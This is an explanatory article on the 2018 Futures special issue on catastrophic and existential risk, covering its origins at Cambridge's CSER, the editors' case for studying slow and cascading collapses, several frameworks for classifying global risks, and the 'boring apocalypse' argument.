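# The 2018 Futures special issue on research in catastrophic and existential risk

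## What was the special issue, and why was it put together?

In September 2018 the academic journal *Futures* published a special issue, "Futures of Research in Catastrophic and Existential Risk", as its volume 102. The contributors write about disasters that could strike most of humanity at once or wipe it out. Some ask how to define and classify such dangers. Others examine a single danger, such as supervolcanic eruptions or the misuse of biology, and ask what scientists and governments could do about it.

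The issue grew out of the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge held in December 2016. Many of the papers began as talks there. CSER names the philosopher Adrian Currie, then a postdoctoral researcher at the centre, as the issue's editor. Currie wrote the introduction with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a CSER colleague with a background in computational genetics. The "fifteen papers" CSER announced are the introduction and fourteen articles.

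CSER was a young institution at the time. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started it in 2012, but according to CSER's *About us* page the first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015. A month later, a three-year project led by Price began with a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. The foundation's description of the grant, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, gives its end date as 30 September 2018, so the special issue came out in the project's last month. The foundation supported the conference and a number of the papers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the same dangers, gave a supplementary grant for the conference.

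Price's project was mainly about new technologies, but it was also meant to enlarge the community of scholars, technologists and policymakers who think about extreme risks, and the conference suited that aim. CRASSH, a Cambridge centre for the humanities and social sciences, advertised three days at Clare College: one on machine intelligence, one on biodiversity, climate and the environment, and one on bioengineering. The organisers invited abstracts from graduate students and from early- and mid-career researchers in any field. CSER's *Videos from our 2016 Conference now online* (2017) lists Claire Craig and Jo Husbands among the keynote speakers, and both later published in the special issue on the subjects of their talks.

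### Catastrophic and existential risk

The two terms in the issue's title have separate meanings. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, define a global catastrophic risk as one that could cause serious harm on a planetary scale. They take this definition from Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection in which 25 experts examined dangers from nuclear war to totalitarianism. Neither pair of editors sets a minimum number of deaths, but other writers do. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, quote one definition that sets the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population, or comparable damage.

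An existential risk is the worst kind of global catastrophic risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the standard definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), which counts a risk as existential if a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition also covers disasters that many people would survive.

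If a brutal dictatorship conquered the whole world but fell after ten years, Bostrom would class it as an "endurable" global risk because humanity could eventually recover, even though it would be horrible for everyone under it and fatal for many. If the same dictatorship lasted forever, humanity could not recover or become what it might otherwise have been, so it would be an existential catastrophe even if the population never shrank.

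That makes the label a matter of judgement, since nobody can observe in advance whether a civilisation would recover. In 2002 Bostrom classed threats to biodiversity and moderate global warming as endurable risks. He also left supervolcanoes and biodiversity loss off his list of sudden extinction threats because they seemed too unlikely to cause extinction. The 2018 issue has a paper on each of them.

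### The field before 2018

Beard and Torres date existential risk studies, the academic field that treats these dangers as a class, to Bostrom's 2002 paper. Scientists had warned of nuclear war and environmental ruin for decades before that, but they mostly addressed one threat at a time. In 2003 Rees published *Our Final Century*, which covered many threats together and gave civilisation about a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years. Beard and Torres think this estimate has little scientific value but grant that it drew attention.

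Bostrom then founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, in 2005 according to Beard and Torres, though Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh seem to place it in 2003. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute opened in 2011, CSER and the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012, an institute at Kyoto University in 2013, the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and a law and governance group at Freiburg in 2016. Governments also began to take some notice. The British government's chief scientific adviser included a chapter on existential risk in the annual report for 2014, and the Finnish government sponsored a report on the subject in 2017.

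*Futures* had already covered this subject twice. In 2009, Tonn and MacGregor's *Are we doomed?* introduced a special issue on human extinction, with papers on nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids, and a framework for writing extinction scenarios. The contributors thought that it would be hard to kill every last human, but that several dangers might combine in unlikely ways to do it.

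The journal returned to the subject in 2015. In *Introduction*, Baum and Tonn (2015) complained that researchers had spent most of their effort on moral philosophy and on estimating the size of the threats, and too little on what to do about them. They put out an open call and did not try to steer the coverage. According to Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Confronting Future Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, the aim was a more practical collection than the 2008 book or the 2009 issue. Its eleven articles include two on refuges, one sceptical about their cost and one about how to build them. In another, Denkenberger and Pearce calculated that if a disaster destroyed agriculture, people could live for at least five years on food made from existing vegetation and fossil fuels, such as mushrooms grown on felled trees and edible bacteria grown on natural gas.

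So Futures had already published a call for practical work three years before Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh made the same call in 2018. They added more about which disasters to study.

Beard and Torres call the early field's usual method the "etiological approach", from the medical word for the study of causes. A researcher picks a trigger, such as an asteroid or an engineered virus, traces the steps from it to mass death, and then looks for a step where someone could break the chain. In a nuclear war, for example, cities burn, the fires lift soot into the upper atmosphere, the soot blocks sunlight, and harvests fail. The 2008 collection follows the same logic, with its chapters sorted into risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts.

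The approach gave a new field a definite task. Beard and Torres point out that it works only where a few simple causal paths lead to the disaster. If a collapse has a dozen contributing causes that reinforce one another, no single trigger explains it, and removing one cause may change very little.

Beard commented on drafts of the 2018 introduction, so this description is not fully independent, but another paper in the special issue supports it. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) also describes a field that looks mostly for single origin events and direct routes to extinction. The 2015 papers on refuges and food were exceptions, since they deal with survival after many different disasters, whatever the cause. The idea of a slow collapse with many causes is also much older than the field. In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, economists and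 officials, published *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer model of population, industry, pollution, food and resources to project where the trends would lead together.

### The editors' argument

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh begin about 70,000 years ago, when the human population may have shrunk to between three and ten thousand people, possibly after a supervolcanic eruption, before it recovered. They add in a note that researchers still dispute the timing and extent of this bottleneck, and the volcano's part in it. They think this survival is weak evidence about humanity's prospects today, because people now depend on one another across the whole planet and have more powerful technology than their ancestors did.

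They then discuss what they call "knock out" events, single blows with direct consequences, such as asteroid impacts, pandemics, physics experiments that go wrong and artificial superintelligence. They want research on these to continue, but argue that researchers who look only for such events will miss cases where a civilisation fails gradually, or through a cascade in which each breakdown sets off the next. Liu and colleagues call gradual failure a "boring apocalypse". In another of the issue's papers, Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza argue that the greatest environmental danger is how little anyone knows about the way ecosystems collapse under several stresses.

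The most interesting support comes from palaeontology. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that even an asteroid strike causes a mass extinction only where living communities have already lost resilience. They cite a 2012 study by Mitchell, Roopnarine and Angielczyk, who found that changes in North American land communities before the end of the Cretaceous made the extinction there worse. If that holds generally, the division between sudden and slow disasters becomes less clear, because the slow damage determines whether the sudden shock is fatal. But Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite only this study of one continent, and they state the point more firmly than it alone can justify.

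They conclude that researchers should study the stability of the systems a shock would hit, as well as the shock itself. Researchers should also take smaller hazards seriously, since a modest shock can bring down an already weak system.

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh write that the difficulty of slow and cascading risks "may mean that they are understudied within this community", but they offer no count of papers or funding. The claim is plausible for existential risk studies, and it is also why the editors want more disciplines in the field. Ecologists and disaster researchers had long worked on gradual breakdown, so much of the missing expertise already existed among people who did not think of themselves as studying existential risk.

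Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh write that attention to different kinds of risk "needn't be a zero-sum game", meaning that one line of research can gain without another losing. People who work on sudden threats could otherwise see a shift of attention as a demotion, and Christine Aicardi and colleagues come close to describing it that way. In their paper in the issue, on the large European neuroscience programme called the Human Brain Project, they call the speculation about general artificial intelligence "somewhat premature" and say it draws attention away from the social and ethical problems of more specialised systems. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept the warning that a strong focus on some risks can hide others.

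The editors give two reasons for covering such different risks together. The first is that a healthy field has room for abrupt and slow disasters, and for near-term and speculative ones. The second is that work on technologies that are already arriving may help with later dangers, because it accustoms scientists and the public to deciding together how a technology should develop, and brings the right experts in early. The second reason is better, since it describes how one kind of work could help the other. The first is closer to a hope, because researchers' hours and grant money are limited, and a centre that hires an ecologist may have to do without a specialist in something else that year. Still, the two kinds of work can compete for funding and both be worth having, which is probably all the editors need to show.

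They want researchers to combine analysis with intervention and to learn how to deal with policymakers, technology companies and the public. Craig's paper shows one reason this is hard. Politicians fear failing to act when they should, while scientists fear announcing a result that turns out to be unsound, so the same uncertain finding can make politicians want to act and scientists want to wait.

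The editors leave open how far such a field should extend. They see existential risk partly as a set of specific threats to study and partly as a way of examining any new technology or public institution, by asking whether it makes a global disaster more or less likely. This broader view explains why the issue includes papers on Korean cities and on criminal trials as well as one on supervolcanoes. The editors admit that it also makes it difficult to say what lies outside the field.

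### The fourteen papers

CSER arranged the articles under four headings: three on global catastrophic risks in general, five on specific risks and interventions, two on technology and ethics, and four on law and policy. Two of the general papers propose ways to classify risks. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin and colleagues, 2018) was written for researchers. *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2017), which circulated as a preprint before the issue appeared, uses a colour code that policymakers were meant to understand quickly.

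The issue's balance of subjects differs from the conference's. One of the conference's three days in 2016 was on machine intelligence, but none of the fourteen papers is mainly about it, while four are mainly about the environment and climate. The table follows CSER's order.

| Authors | Subject |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Slow collapse, and the weaknesses in society that allow it |
| Avin and colleagues | A classification of global catastrophic risks |
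| Turchin and Denkenberger | A colour-coded scale for explaining risks to policymakers |
| Kareiva and Carranza | Existential risk from the collapse of ecosystems |
| Denkenberger and Blair | Ways to prevent or weaken supervolcanic eruptions |
| Halstead | Whether research on cooling the planet with stratospheric particles raises or lowers existential risk |
| Currie | The governance of geoengineering research, after a cancelled British experiment |
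| Kim and Song | How well Korean cities can cope with climate change |
| Husbands | How to present the risks of biological research that others could misuse |
| Aicardi, Fothergill, Rainey and colleagues | Foresight and ethics in the Human Brain Project |
| Crowley, Shang and Dando | New incapacitating chemicals and the treaty against chemical weapons |
| Binder | Criminal prosecutions after disasters other than terrorism |
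| Craig | How the British government handles and communicates extreme risks |
| Jones, O'Brien and Ryan | Representing future generations in British policymaking |

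## How does "Classifying global catastrophic risks" sort dangers?

Most earlier researchers had sorted global dangers by cause. In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, Shahar Avin and five CSER colleagues, including Rees and the conservation biologist William Sutherland, instead sorted them by what would break, how the damage would spread across the world, and why people would fail to stop it. They hoped to show what very different disasters have in common and to find combinations that nobody had studied.

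"Classifying global catastrophic risks" gives the example of a large asteroid. People lack the technology to deflect it, which is a failure of prevention. The impact throws up dust that spreads around the planet (the global spread mechanism) and blocks sunlight for so long that the world's food system (the critical system) fails. A second human failure is that people have no other way to feed themselves while the sky is dark. Nobody can hold back the dust, but engineers could learn to deflect the asteroid, and governments could prepare other sources of food.

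### The three dimensions

Avin and colleagues call a system critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. They build on research into "planetary boundaries", in which scientists estimate how far people can safely disturb environmental processes such as the nitrogen cycle. They extend the idea beyond the environment and arrange critical systems in seven levels: physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole organism, ecological and sociotechnological.

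Higher levels depend on lower ones. A person needs working organs, for example, and organs need working cells. At the top, food supply and health care keep the population at its present size and help people recover from shocks. A power grid is critical only to humanity "in its current form", because billions of people now depend on it, though humans lived without electricity for most of their history.

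Most failures stay local. A regional crop failure falls far short of a global catastrophe unless something carries the damage further, and Avin and colleagues describe three classes of mechanism that could:

- **Natural global scale:** some events are large enough to affect the whole planet directly, while air and water can carry dust or toxins from others.
- **Human-made networks:** these include airports, the internet and the online exchange of ideas and designs.
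- **Replicators:** these are things that copy themselves, such as bacteria, computer worms and, more loosely, ideologies.

The mechanisms can combine. Infected passengers can carry a bacterium through the world's airports in days, and an amateur biologist might make a pathogen at home with instructions from an online forum.

The third dimension covers failures of prevention and mitigation, at four levels: individual, interpersonal, institutional and beyond institutional. Short-term thinking affects both individuals and institutions, while political conflicts and rival ideas of justice make it harder for countries to cooperate. Avin and colleagues use the Fukushima nuclear accident as a small-scale example. The Japanese authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it, and people moved back and forth between the industry and its regulator.

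### Why the tables leave out human failures

The paper's main table covers only critical systems and spread mechanisms, and a pandemic shows why. A natural pandemic appears in the table as the letter "p" where anatomical systems meet biological replicators, and also under human networks and dispersal by air and water. But a government that wants to prevent a pandemic needs to know how one might start. If it has spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, it can spend more, but that would not stop a pathogen from escaping from a laboratory.

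A laboratory escape can itself have several causes. A technician may lack skill or misjudge the danger. The laboratory may have too few staff or the wrong incentives, and outside bodies may fail to monitor it or enforce the rules. A full table would have to list these failures separately for every cell marked "p". Avin and colleagues judged such a table too difficult to produce in practice and left it to a later, collaborative project. The tables therefore omit the human failures, which are often what a government can most directly change.

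The main table covers eight scenarios: asteroid impact, supervolcanic eruption, natural pandemic, ecosystem collapse, nuclear war, an engineered pathogen, weaponised artificial intelligence, and the sudden end of a geoengineering programme that had been cooling the planet. Each cell's colour shows how many of these scenarios are likely to disable a particular system worldwide by a particular route: grey for none, light pink for one, dark pink for two, and red for three or more.

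A companion table uses the same grid for six ways to reduce risk: asteroid deflection, more robust digital systems, food production without photosynthesis, limits on human contact during a pandemic, nuclear disarmament, and restrictions on the spread of risky technologies.

Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear wars are unrelated, but all three could darken the sky for years and starve people. Food that needs no sunlight would help after any of them, so Avin and colleagues' main conclusion is that it may deserve more attention than anyone studying the three separately would give it. The argument is sound but did not originate with their table, since Denkenberger and Pearce, whom they cite, had already made the case for such foods.

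The paper also suggested studying how society would function if a pandemic forced people to limit contact. Covid-19 emerged about two years later, and this research turned out to be needed.

### Problems with counting scenarios

Avin and colleagues concede that a measure does not deserve priority just because it addresses several risks, since probability, effectiveness and cost also matter and a coloured cell does not show them. They treat a crowded cell as a reason to compare the risks in more detail.

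The count also depends on how finely someone divides the scenarios. Natural and engineered pathogens have separate letters, while all nuclear wars share one. If the table listed regional and full-scale nuclear wars separately, some cells would turn a darker colour although the danger had not changed. Overlapping systems cause a similar problem. Avin and colleagues admit that ocean acidity is hard to separate from the water, carbon and sulphur cycles, so one physical disturbance can fill several cells.

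Grey cells are also ambiguous. Avin and colleagues want researchers to explore neglected combinations in the hope of finding unknown dangers, but a grey cell means only that none of the eight chosen scenarios is likely to do damage there. The combination may be harmless, or nobody may have thought about it.

The green table records only benefits, so it cannot show when a measure that helps in one disaster does harm in another. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which parts of the world could best withstand seven kinds of catastrophe, supports the emphasis on food, because self-sufficiency in food is among the advantages that recur most often. But many of the advantages conflict. Geographic isolation helps in several scenarios, yet even Australia, which does well in the widest range of them, would need international trade.

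One historical example is also weak. Avin and colleagues write that the people of Easter Island cut down too many palms to make canoes, which damaged the island's ecology and then its food supply until their society failed. Archaeologists dispute this story, and the paper's only source for it is a three-page article from 2006. If there was no such collapse, the island cannot illustrate how ecological damage brings down a food system, though the classification does not depend on the example.

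### Adding probability: the six-colour scale

Turchin and Denkenberger's colour code for policymakers covers the probabilities that Avin and colleagues leave out. They modelled it on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public how dangerous an asteroid is.

Turchin and Denkenberger give each risk a colour, based mainly on the estimated chance that it will cause human extinction within a hundred years. Most colours cover a hundredfold range of probabilities, because they doubt that anyone can be more precise. They may then move a risk up a colour if people need to act within about five years. They match each colour to a level of government action taken from an earlier classification by Tonn and Stiefel.

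| Colour | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Example | Level of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | The Sun becomes a red giant | None |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Asteroid impact | Minor tax incentives |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Supervolcanic eruption | Major public programmes |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Full-scale nuclear war | An effort like the Manhattan Project |
| Red | 10–100% | Failure to control advanced AI | Rationing and strict regulation |
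| Purple | Imminent | A world war about to start | A war economy |

The three disasters that block sunlight each have a different colour here, and the bands for asteroids and nuclear war differ by a factor of 10,000. On these figures, almost all the protection against extinction from food produced without sunlight would come from its use after a nuclear war.

But the figures are shaky. For example, Turchin and Denkenberger put the chance that nuclear war will destroy civilisation this century at very roughly 10%, and they assume that one collapse in ten would become an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives about 1%, which puts nuclear war in the orange category.

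Elsewhere they quote Luke Oman, a co-author of a 2007 study of nuclear winter, who estimated a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 chance that a severe nuclear winter would leave no survivors. Multiplied by the same 10%, that gives at most 0.001%, which would put nuclear war in green with the asteroids. The estimates differ partly because Oman's does not cover a civilisation that collapses and dies out much later. Even so, they differ by a factor of a thousand or more, which is a large gap for a scale meant to guide spending.

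Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that extinction has no past frequency to measure, that there are many expert opinions but little data on new technologies, and that one risk can change the probability of another. They therefore allow experts to agree on a colour without a usable number, and give AI as a case where this might be necessary. This makes the scale easier to use, but a politician who sees "red" cannot tell whether it is based on a calculation or a shared impression.

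### Adding human action: three layers of defence

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) start from the human failures that Avin and colleagues left out of their tables. They decline to sort risks by the life-support system they damage because they want to know where people could intervene. For example, natural and engineered pandemics might harm the same organs and spread through the same airports, but they may call for different policies.

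"Classifying global catastrophic risks" describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The paper gives each risk one label per layer, for how it starts, how it grows and how it reaches the last survivors. An asteroid is "natural" in origin, "large" in scale because it does global damage at once, and a "habitat" risk at the end because it ruins the conditions for growing food.

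This separates cases that share a letter in Avin and colleagues' table. If a false alarm starts a nuclear war and nuclear winter kills everyone, the war is an "accident" that ends as a habitat risk. If a conventional war escalates and civilisation never recovers, that war is a "conflict" that ends with the loss of a vital capability. Better warning systems might prevent the false alarm but do little to stop the escalation.

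The scheme also comes with a simple formula:

p = c × g × e

The probability p that a risk causes extinction is the product of three probabilities: c, that it causes a catastrophe; g, that the catastrophe becomes global; and e, that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. Halving any one of the three halves p, so a planner should look for the one that is easiest to halve. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 because nobody can contain the damage after impact. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise spending on deflection, which lowers c, and on secure food, which lowers e.

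Avin and colleagues' asteroid example points to the same two measures, but the formula also gives a reason not to spend on response. The formula does not show how to divide money between different risks, and it ignores interactions between the layers. For instance, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the spread of a disease but also delay research into a treatment. The scheme covers only extinction, while Avin and colleagues include disasters that most people might survive.

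Cotton-Barratt and colleagues see the two classifications as complementary. They count 45 critical systems in the earlier paper and think such a full list can help people find weak points that many risks share. They seem right, since the longer list is better for deciding which experts to invite, while the three layers are better for deciding what to do.

### The repository and the bibliography

Avin and colleagues knew that their tables would go out of date, so they proposed that experts on each critical system, spread mechanism and type of prevention write short summaries of the evidence. Editors would collect these summaries in a central repository and update them regularly. One model for this was the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, an online reference work that specialists write and revise.

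CSER does not seem to have built the repository, as none of the nine entries in its list of research tools is of this kind. CSER researchers reprinted the paper in 2024 with a note that the text still dated from before Covid-19.

*Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2020) describes the nearest equivalent, a bibliography called the Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA). Four of the six people who wrote the classification, including Avin, also worked on TERRA. A program searches Scopus, a database of academic publications, for phrases such as "human extinction", and volunteers read the titles and abstracts to decide which publications are relevant. By the end of August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 publications, of which 2,313 were judged relevant by at least one of them.

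Shackelford and colleagues used these decisions to train a neural network, which now selects new publications for people to check. In a test on its most inclusive setting, it found about 96% of the relevant publications, but only about a quarter of its selections were relevant. The human readers often disagreed with each other. Of the publications that at least two people had assessed, 1,722 had at least one vote for relevance, but only 628 had two or more. Editors of an expert repository would probably also have disagreed about what to include.

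CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)* is still running and offers monthly updates going back to June 2019. It sorts publications by type of danger, such as biotechnology or climate change, but does not summarise them. Shackelford and colleagues imagine a later "Doomsday Database" with evidence on the probability and impact of each type of risk, though they admit that it is difficult to see how to get from a bibliography to such a database. Planners could use it to group risks that affect the same critical systems or spread in the same way, as Avin and colleagues wanted.

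### How CSER has used the classification

CSER researchers have mostly reused the three questions without the coloured tables. In January 2021, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues recommended the three-part analysis to a British parliamentary committee in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*. They applied it to climate change: greenhouse gas emissions damage agriculture, the global weather system spreads the damage, and conflicting interests prevent a solution. They also advised the government to strengthen systems that several dangers threaten, such as power and food, instead of preparing for each hazard separately. This advice uses the reasoning behind the sunless-food example but doesn't require officials to consult a table.

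Simon Beard, Avin and five others applied the classification at greater length in a paper that CSER introduces in *What is Climate Change’s Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk?* (2021). They used the list of critical systems to argue that earlier climate studies had focused on physical changes and direct harm to the body, such as heat stress, and had neglected food and politics. They also described a loop in which ecological damage, food shortages and political conflict make one another worse. The classification helped them find a plausible route to disaster, but they could not use it to estimate how likely that route was.

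In the 2024 reprint, CSER credits the paper with providing a framework for "much of CSER's research". This is CSER's description of its own work, but the parliamentary evidence and the climate paper support it. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) cited the classification for the systems people depend on. The group included Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped write the classification, but they built their own framework around hazards, society's vulnerability to them and the ways a connected world amplifies the damage.

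## What is a boring apocalypse, and how far has the idea carried?

A boring apocalypse is a collapse caused by slow failures that worsen one another, without a spectacular blow such as an asteroid strike. Liu and colleagues, three scholars of disaster law and policy at the University of Copenhagen, presented the idea at the 2016 Cambridge conference. They call Avin and colleagues' classification "elegant" but do not compare it with their own.

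They accept Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. Their complaint is that researchers have studied too few of the ways one could happen. The argument has four steps:

1. An existential hazard, meaning one large enough to cause an existential catastrophe by itself, is sufficient for such a catastrophe but not necessary.
2. The damage a hazard does also depends on weaknesses in human society (vulnerability) and on the points at which the hazard can reach them (exposure).
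3. Past civilisations that had become fragile fell to small shocks.
4. A world that removed only the great hazards could therefore still collapse, and its governments might wrongly believe that they were safe.

Most of the weight rests on the history, because the first two steps show only that a small shock could end civilisation in principle.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu and colleagues borrow their basic formula from disaster studies:

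Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

"Governing Boring Apocalypses" uses an earthquake to explain vulnerability and exposure. A major earthquake threatens a city only if the city is vulnerable, meaning its buildings or institutions would fail in a quake of that strength, and exposed, meaning it stands in an earthquake zone. Nobody can prevent the earthquake, but engineers can strengthen the buildings and planners can put new districts somewhere else.

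In a note, Liu and colleagues say that the formula shows how the variables are related and is "not a mathematically valid equation". They give no units for its three terms. Each term in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula is a probability, so a planner can multiply them. In Liu and colleagues' formula, the multiplication sign means little more than that all three things have to be present.

The variants of the formula differ in where the word "existential" goes:

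- **Existential hazard × vulnerability × exposure.** A physics experiment might go so wrong that life near Earth became impossible. Stronger institutions would not help, so people would have to prevent the event itself.
- **Hazard × existential vulnerability × exposure.** Society is so fragile that an ordinary shock could bring it down.
- **Hazard × vulnerability × existential exposure.** An ordinary shock can reach so much of what people depend on that the damage becomes existential.

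The last two are the boring apocalypses. Liu and colleagues concede that even these need a trigger, since a vulnerability cannot turn into a catastrophe without some outside input. But the trigger could be an event that nobody notices, or many minor ones. This makes the idea hard to test against history, because small shocks are so common that a historian could find one before almost any collapse.

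### Four kinds of vulnerability

Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them, using categories based partly on legal ones. Ontological vulnerabilities, such as the need for food, water and air, come with being human. Passive vulnerabilities result from omission (failing to act), and active ones from negligence (acting without enough care). Intentional vulnerabilities are those that someone keeps on purpose.

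Their main example of an intentional vulnerability is the American policy of being ready to launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, even though warning systems can fail. They argue that some danger of accident is part of the design, and quote the theorist Kenneth Boulding, who observed that nuclear weapons would deter nobody if the probability of their going off were zero.

"Governing Boring Apocalypses" further divides passive and active vulnerabilities into three types. Built vulnerabilities lie in technology and infrastructure, institutional ones come from the top down, and cultural ones come from the public's habits and beliefs.

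| | Passive (omission) | Active (negligence) |
|---|---|---|
| Built | No system to defend against asteroids | Centralised, uniform power grids that a solar flare could disable |
| Institutional | Too little public investment in food for a volcanic winter | Failure to coordinate on a known danger such as climate change |
| Cultural | A public that dismisses disaster scenarios as science fiction | Distrust of the authorities that hampers disaster relief |

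Exposure has the same four categories and is further divided into exposure of society and exposure of nature. New Orleans is the most useful example. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions on rebuilding the city and encouraged people to return, although it knew the city would not be safe even with better defences. Liu and colleagues do not condemn this. People stay in dangerous places for reasons of culture, history and money, and Liu and colleagues think governments at every level make similar choices.

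The categories overlap a good deal. AI appears as an intentional vulnerability in one table, as an indirect exposure in another, and in the text as an example of a technology that creates existential hazards. Liu and colleagues admit that the line between active and passive institutional vulnerability is thin. They also class risky physics experiments as an exposure rather than a hazard because people decide to carry them out. By that reasoning, most technological dangers would be exposures, and the remaining hazards would be mainly natural events.

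This would be a serious fault if the formula were a real calculation, because it could count the same danger twice, but it matters less for a checklist. A lawyer who reads the table can at least see that someone would have to build a missing asteroid defence, while launch on warning is a deliberate policy that someone would have to change.

### Harm from AI short of superintelligence

Much of the AI risk research that Liu and colleagues describe concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and how to keep its goals aligned with human values. They think this work is necessary, but under their first premise, superintelligence may be enough to end humanity and still not be the only way AI could contribute to that outcome.

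They take surveillance as an example. AI that combines hacking, drones and data analysis could help governments catch someone engineering a pandemic. A totalitarian regime could use the same system to identify exactly whom to repress. The system could also reveal where a country hides its nuclear weapons, which would make nuclear deterrence less stable because an enemy might hope to destroy them all in a first strike.

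Their other example is closer to a boring apocalypse. AI might put people out of work, automate cyberattacks, spread propaganda and upset the balance of power between countries. None of this would be an existential catastrophe, but it could leave the public anxious and distrustful, push governments into hasty regulation, and damage international cooperation so badly that countries could no longer deal with engineered diseases or climate change.

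Every link in that chain is plausible, but Liu and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of them is. Fear of a technology also does not always make cooperation worse. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) gives a counterexample. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention then banned hostile uses of such techniques. The ban seems to have held back further research.

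### From local collapse to permanent collapse

Liu and colleagues draw their history mostly from well-known general books and do not examine any one collapse in detail. They take Jared Diamond's idea that civilisations can decline slowly, from many interacting causes. They also take a different picture from Niall Ferguson, in which a civilisation seems stable for a long time and then falls suddenly, like a sandcastle that collapses when one more grain lands on it.

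The two accounts are compatible only if the weakness builds up slowly and the end comes fast. In that case, "boring" would not describe the last stage of a boring apocalypse, and people might get little warning of it.

A bigger problem is scale, since Liu and colleagues call the earlier collapses "limited". When one civilisation fell, people elsewhere carried on, and the existence of a modern industrial world shows that none of those collapses was existential. To get from these cases to a global collapse, Liu and colleagues add that once-separate civilisations have now merged, a claim they support with a reference to Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens* but do not develop.

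The point is reasonable, but connection can both reduce and increase risk. A country whose harvest fails can import food, which an isolated society could not do, but a failure in one place can now do damage everywhere. Similarly, if someone ties together a hundred ladders leaning against a wall, each is less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. The effects of a small accident can spread, as when a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the disruption cost billions of dollars in trade, though trade also recovered.

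A worldwide collapse would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense only if it were permanent. Survivors might be unable to rebuild industry, for instance because earlier generations had used up the easily reached coal and oil. Whether that would stop them is an open question, and Liu and colleagues do not discuss it. They make a good case that ordinary shocks could cause a global catastrophe, but the case that such a catastrophe would be existential is much weaker.

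### False security, and the risks of the cure

Liu and colleagues write that preventing a nuclear war would be a hollow achievement if social strife or ecosystem collapse destroyed humanity a few decades later. That is true, but preventing the war would still have lowered the overall risk and given humanity those decades. Work on hazards would make things worse only if it led people to neglect something else.

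They suggest this could happen if politicians who lack the will for difficult reforms adopted a simple technical measure, such as more vaccine production capacity, and then treated the problem as solved. They give no example of politicians doing this with an existential risk. A government could misuse their own approach in the same way, by publishing a resilience strategy and changing very little.

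Liu and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Attempts to reduce vulnerability might create new dangers, which they compare to the harm a doctor can do while treating a patient. A possible example from their table is geoengineering, which could backfire badly if interrupted. They also accept that social and political approaches are subject to the usual failings of institutions, and that a more complicated picture of risk makes it harder to decide what to do. They consider it open to discussion whether the gain is worth that added difficulty.

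Their strongest practical point is that if the danger lies partly in fragile food supplies or power grids, people can start to adapt now, and the work would also be useful in smaller disasters. People who think only of a single deadly event may see no sense in adapting, since nobody can adapt to extinction.

### The case for ranking hazards

The best-known example of the approach that Liu and colleagues criticise is *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord assessed a series of dangers separately and put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, with AI as the largest contributor.

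Studying each hazard separately has strong advantages. A funder with a fixed budget can compare the dangers and decide where money would do the most good, and a specialist in asteroids or viruses has a definite problem to solve. Liu and colleagues' own first premise also supports this approach. If a single existential hazard is enough to cause a catastrophe, somebody has to work on each one, however strong society is in other ways.

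A minister with a few hours to spend on the subject would get more guidance from Ord than from Liu and colleagues. They say that law and policy can do least about ontological vulnerabilities and most about intentional ones, and that sorting vulnerabilities this way helps people put limited resources where they can achieve something. But this ranks vulnerabilities by how easily people could change them, not by how much danger they add. They class greeting customs that bring people into close contact as an active cultural vulnerability and nuclear launch policy as an intentional one, but their tables don't show which adds more to the risk.

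Ord also leaves some room for indirect causes. Cremer and Kemp explain that he separates direct "risks" from "risk factors", which make an existential catastrophe more likely without causing it themselves. They add that he thinks both deserve some resources, with priority for the direct risks. So the disagreement is partly about emphasis.

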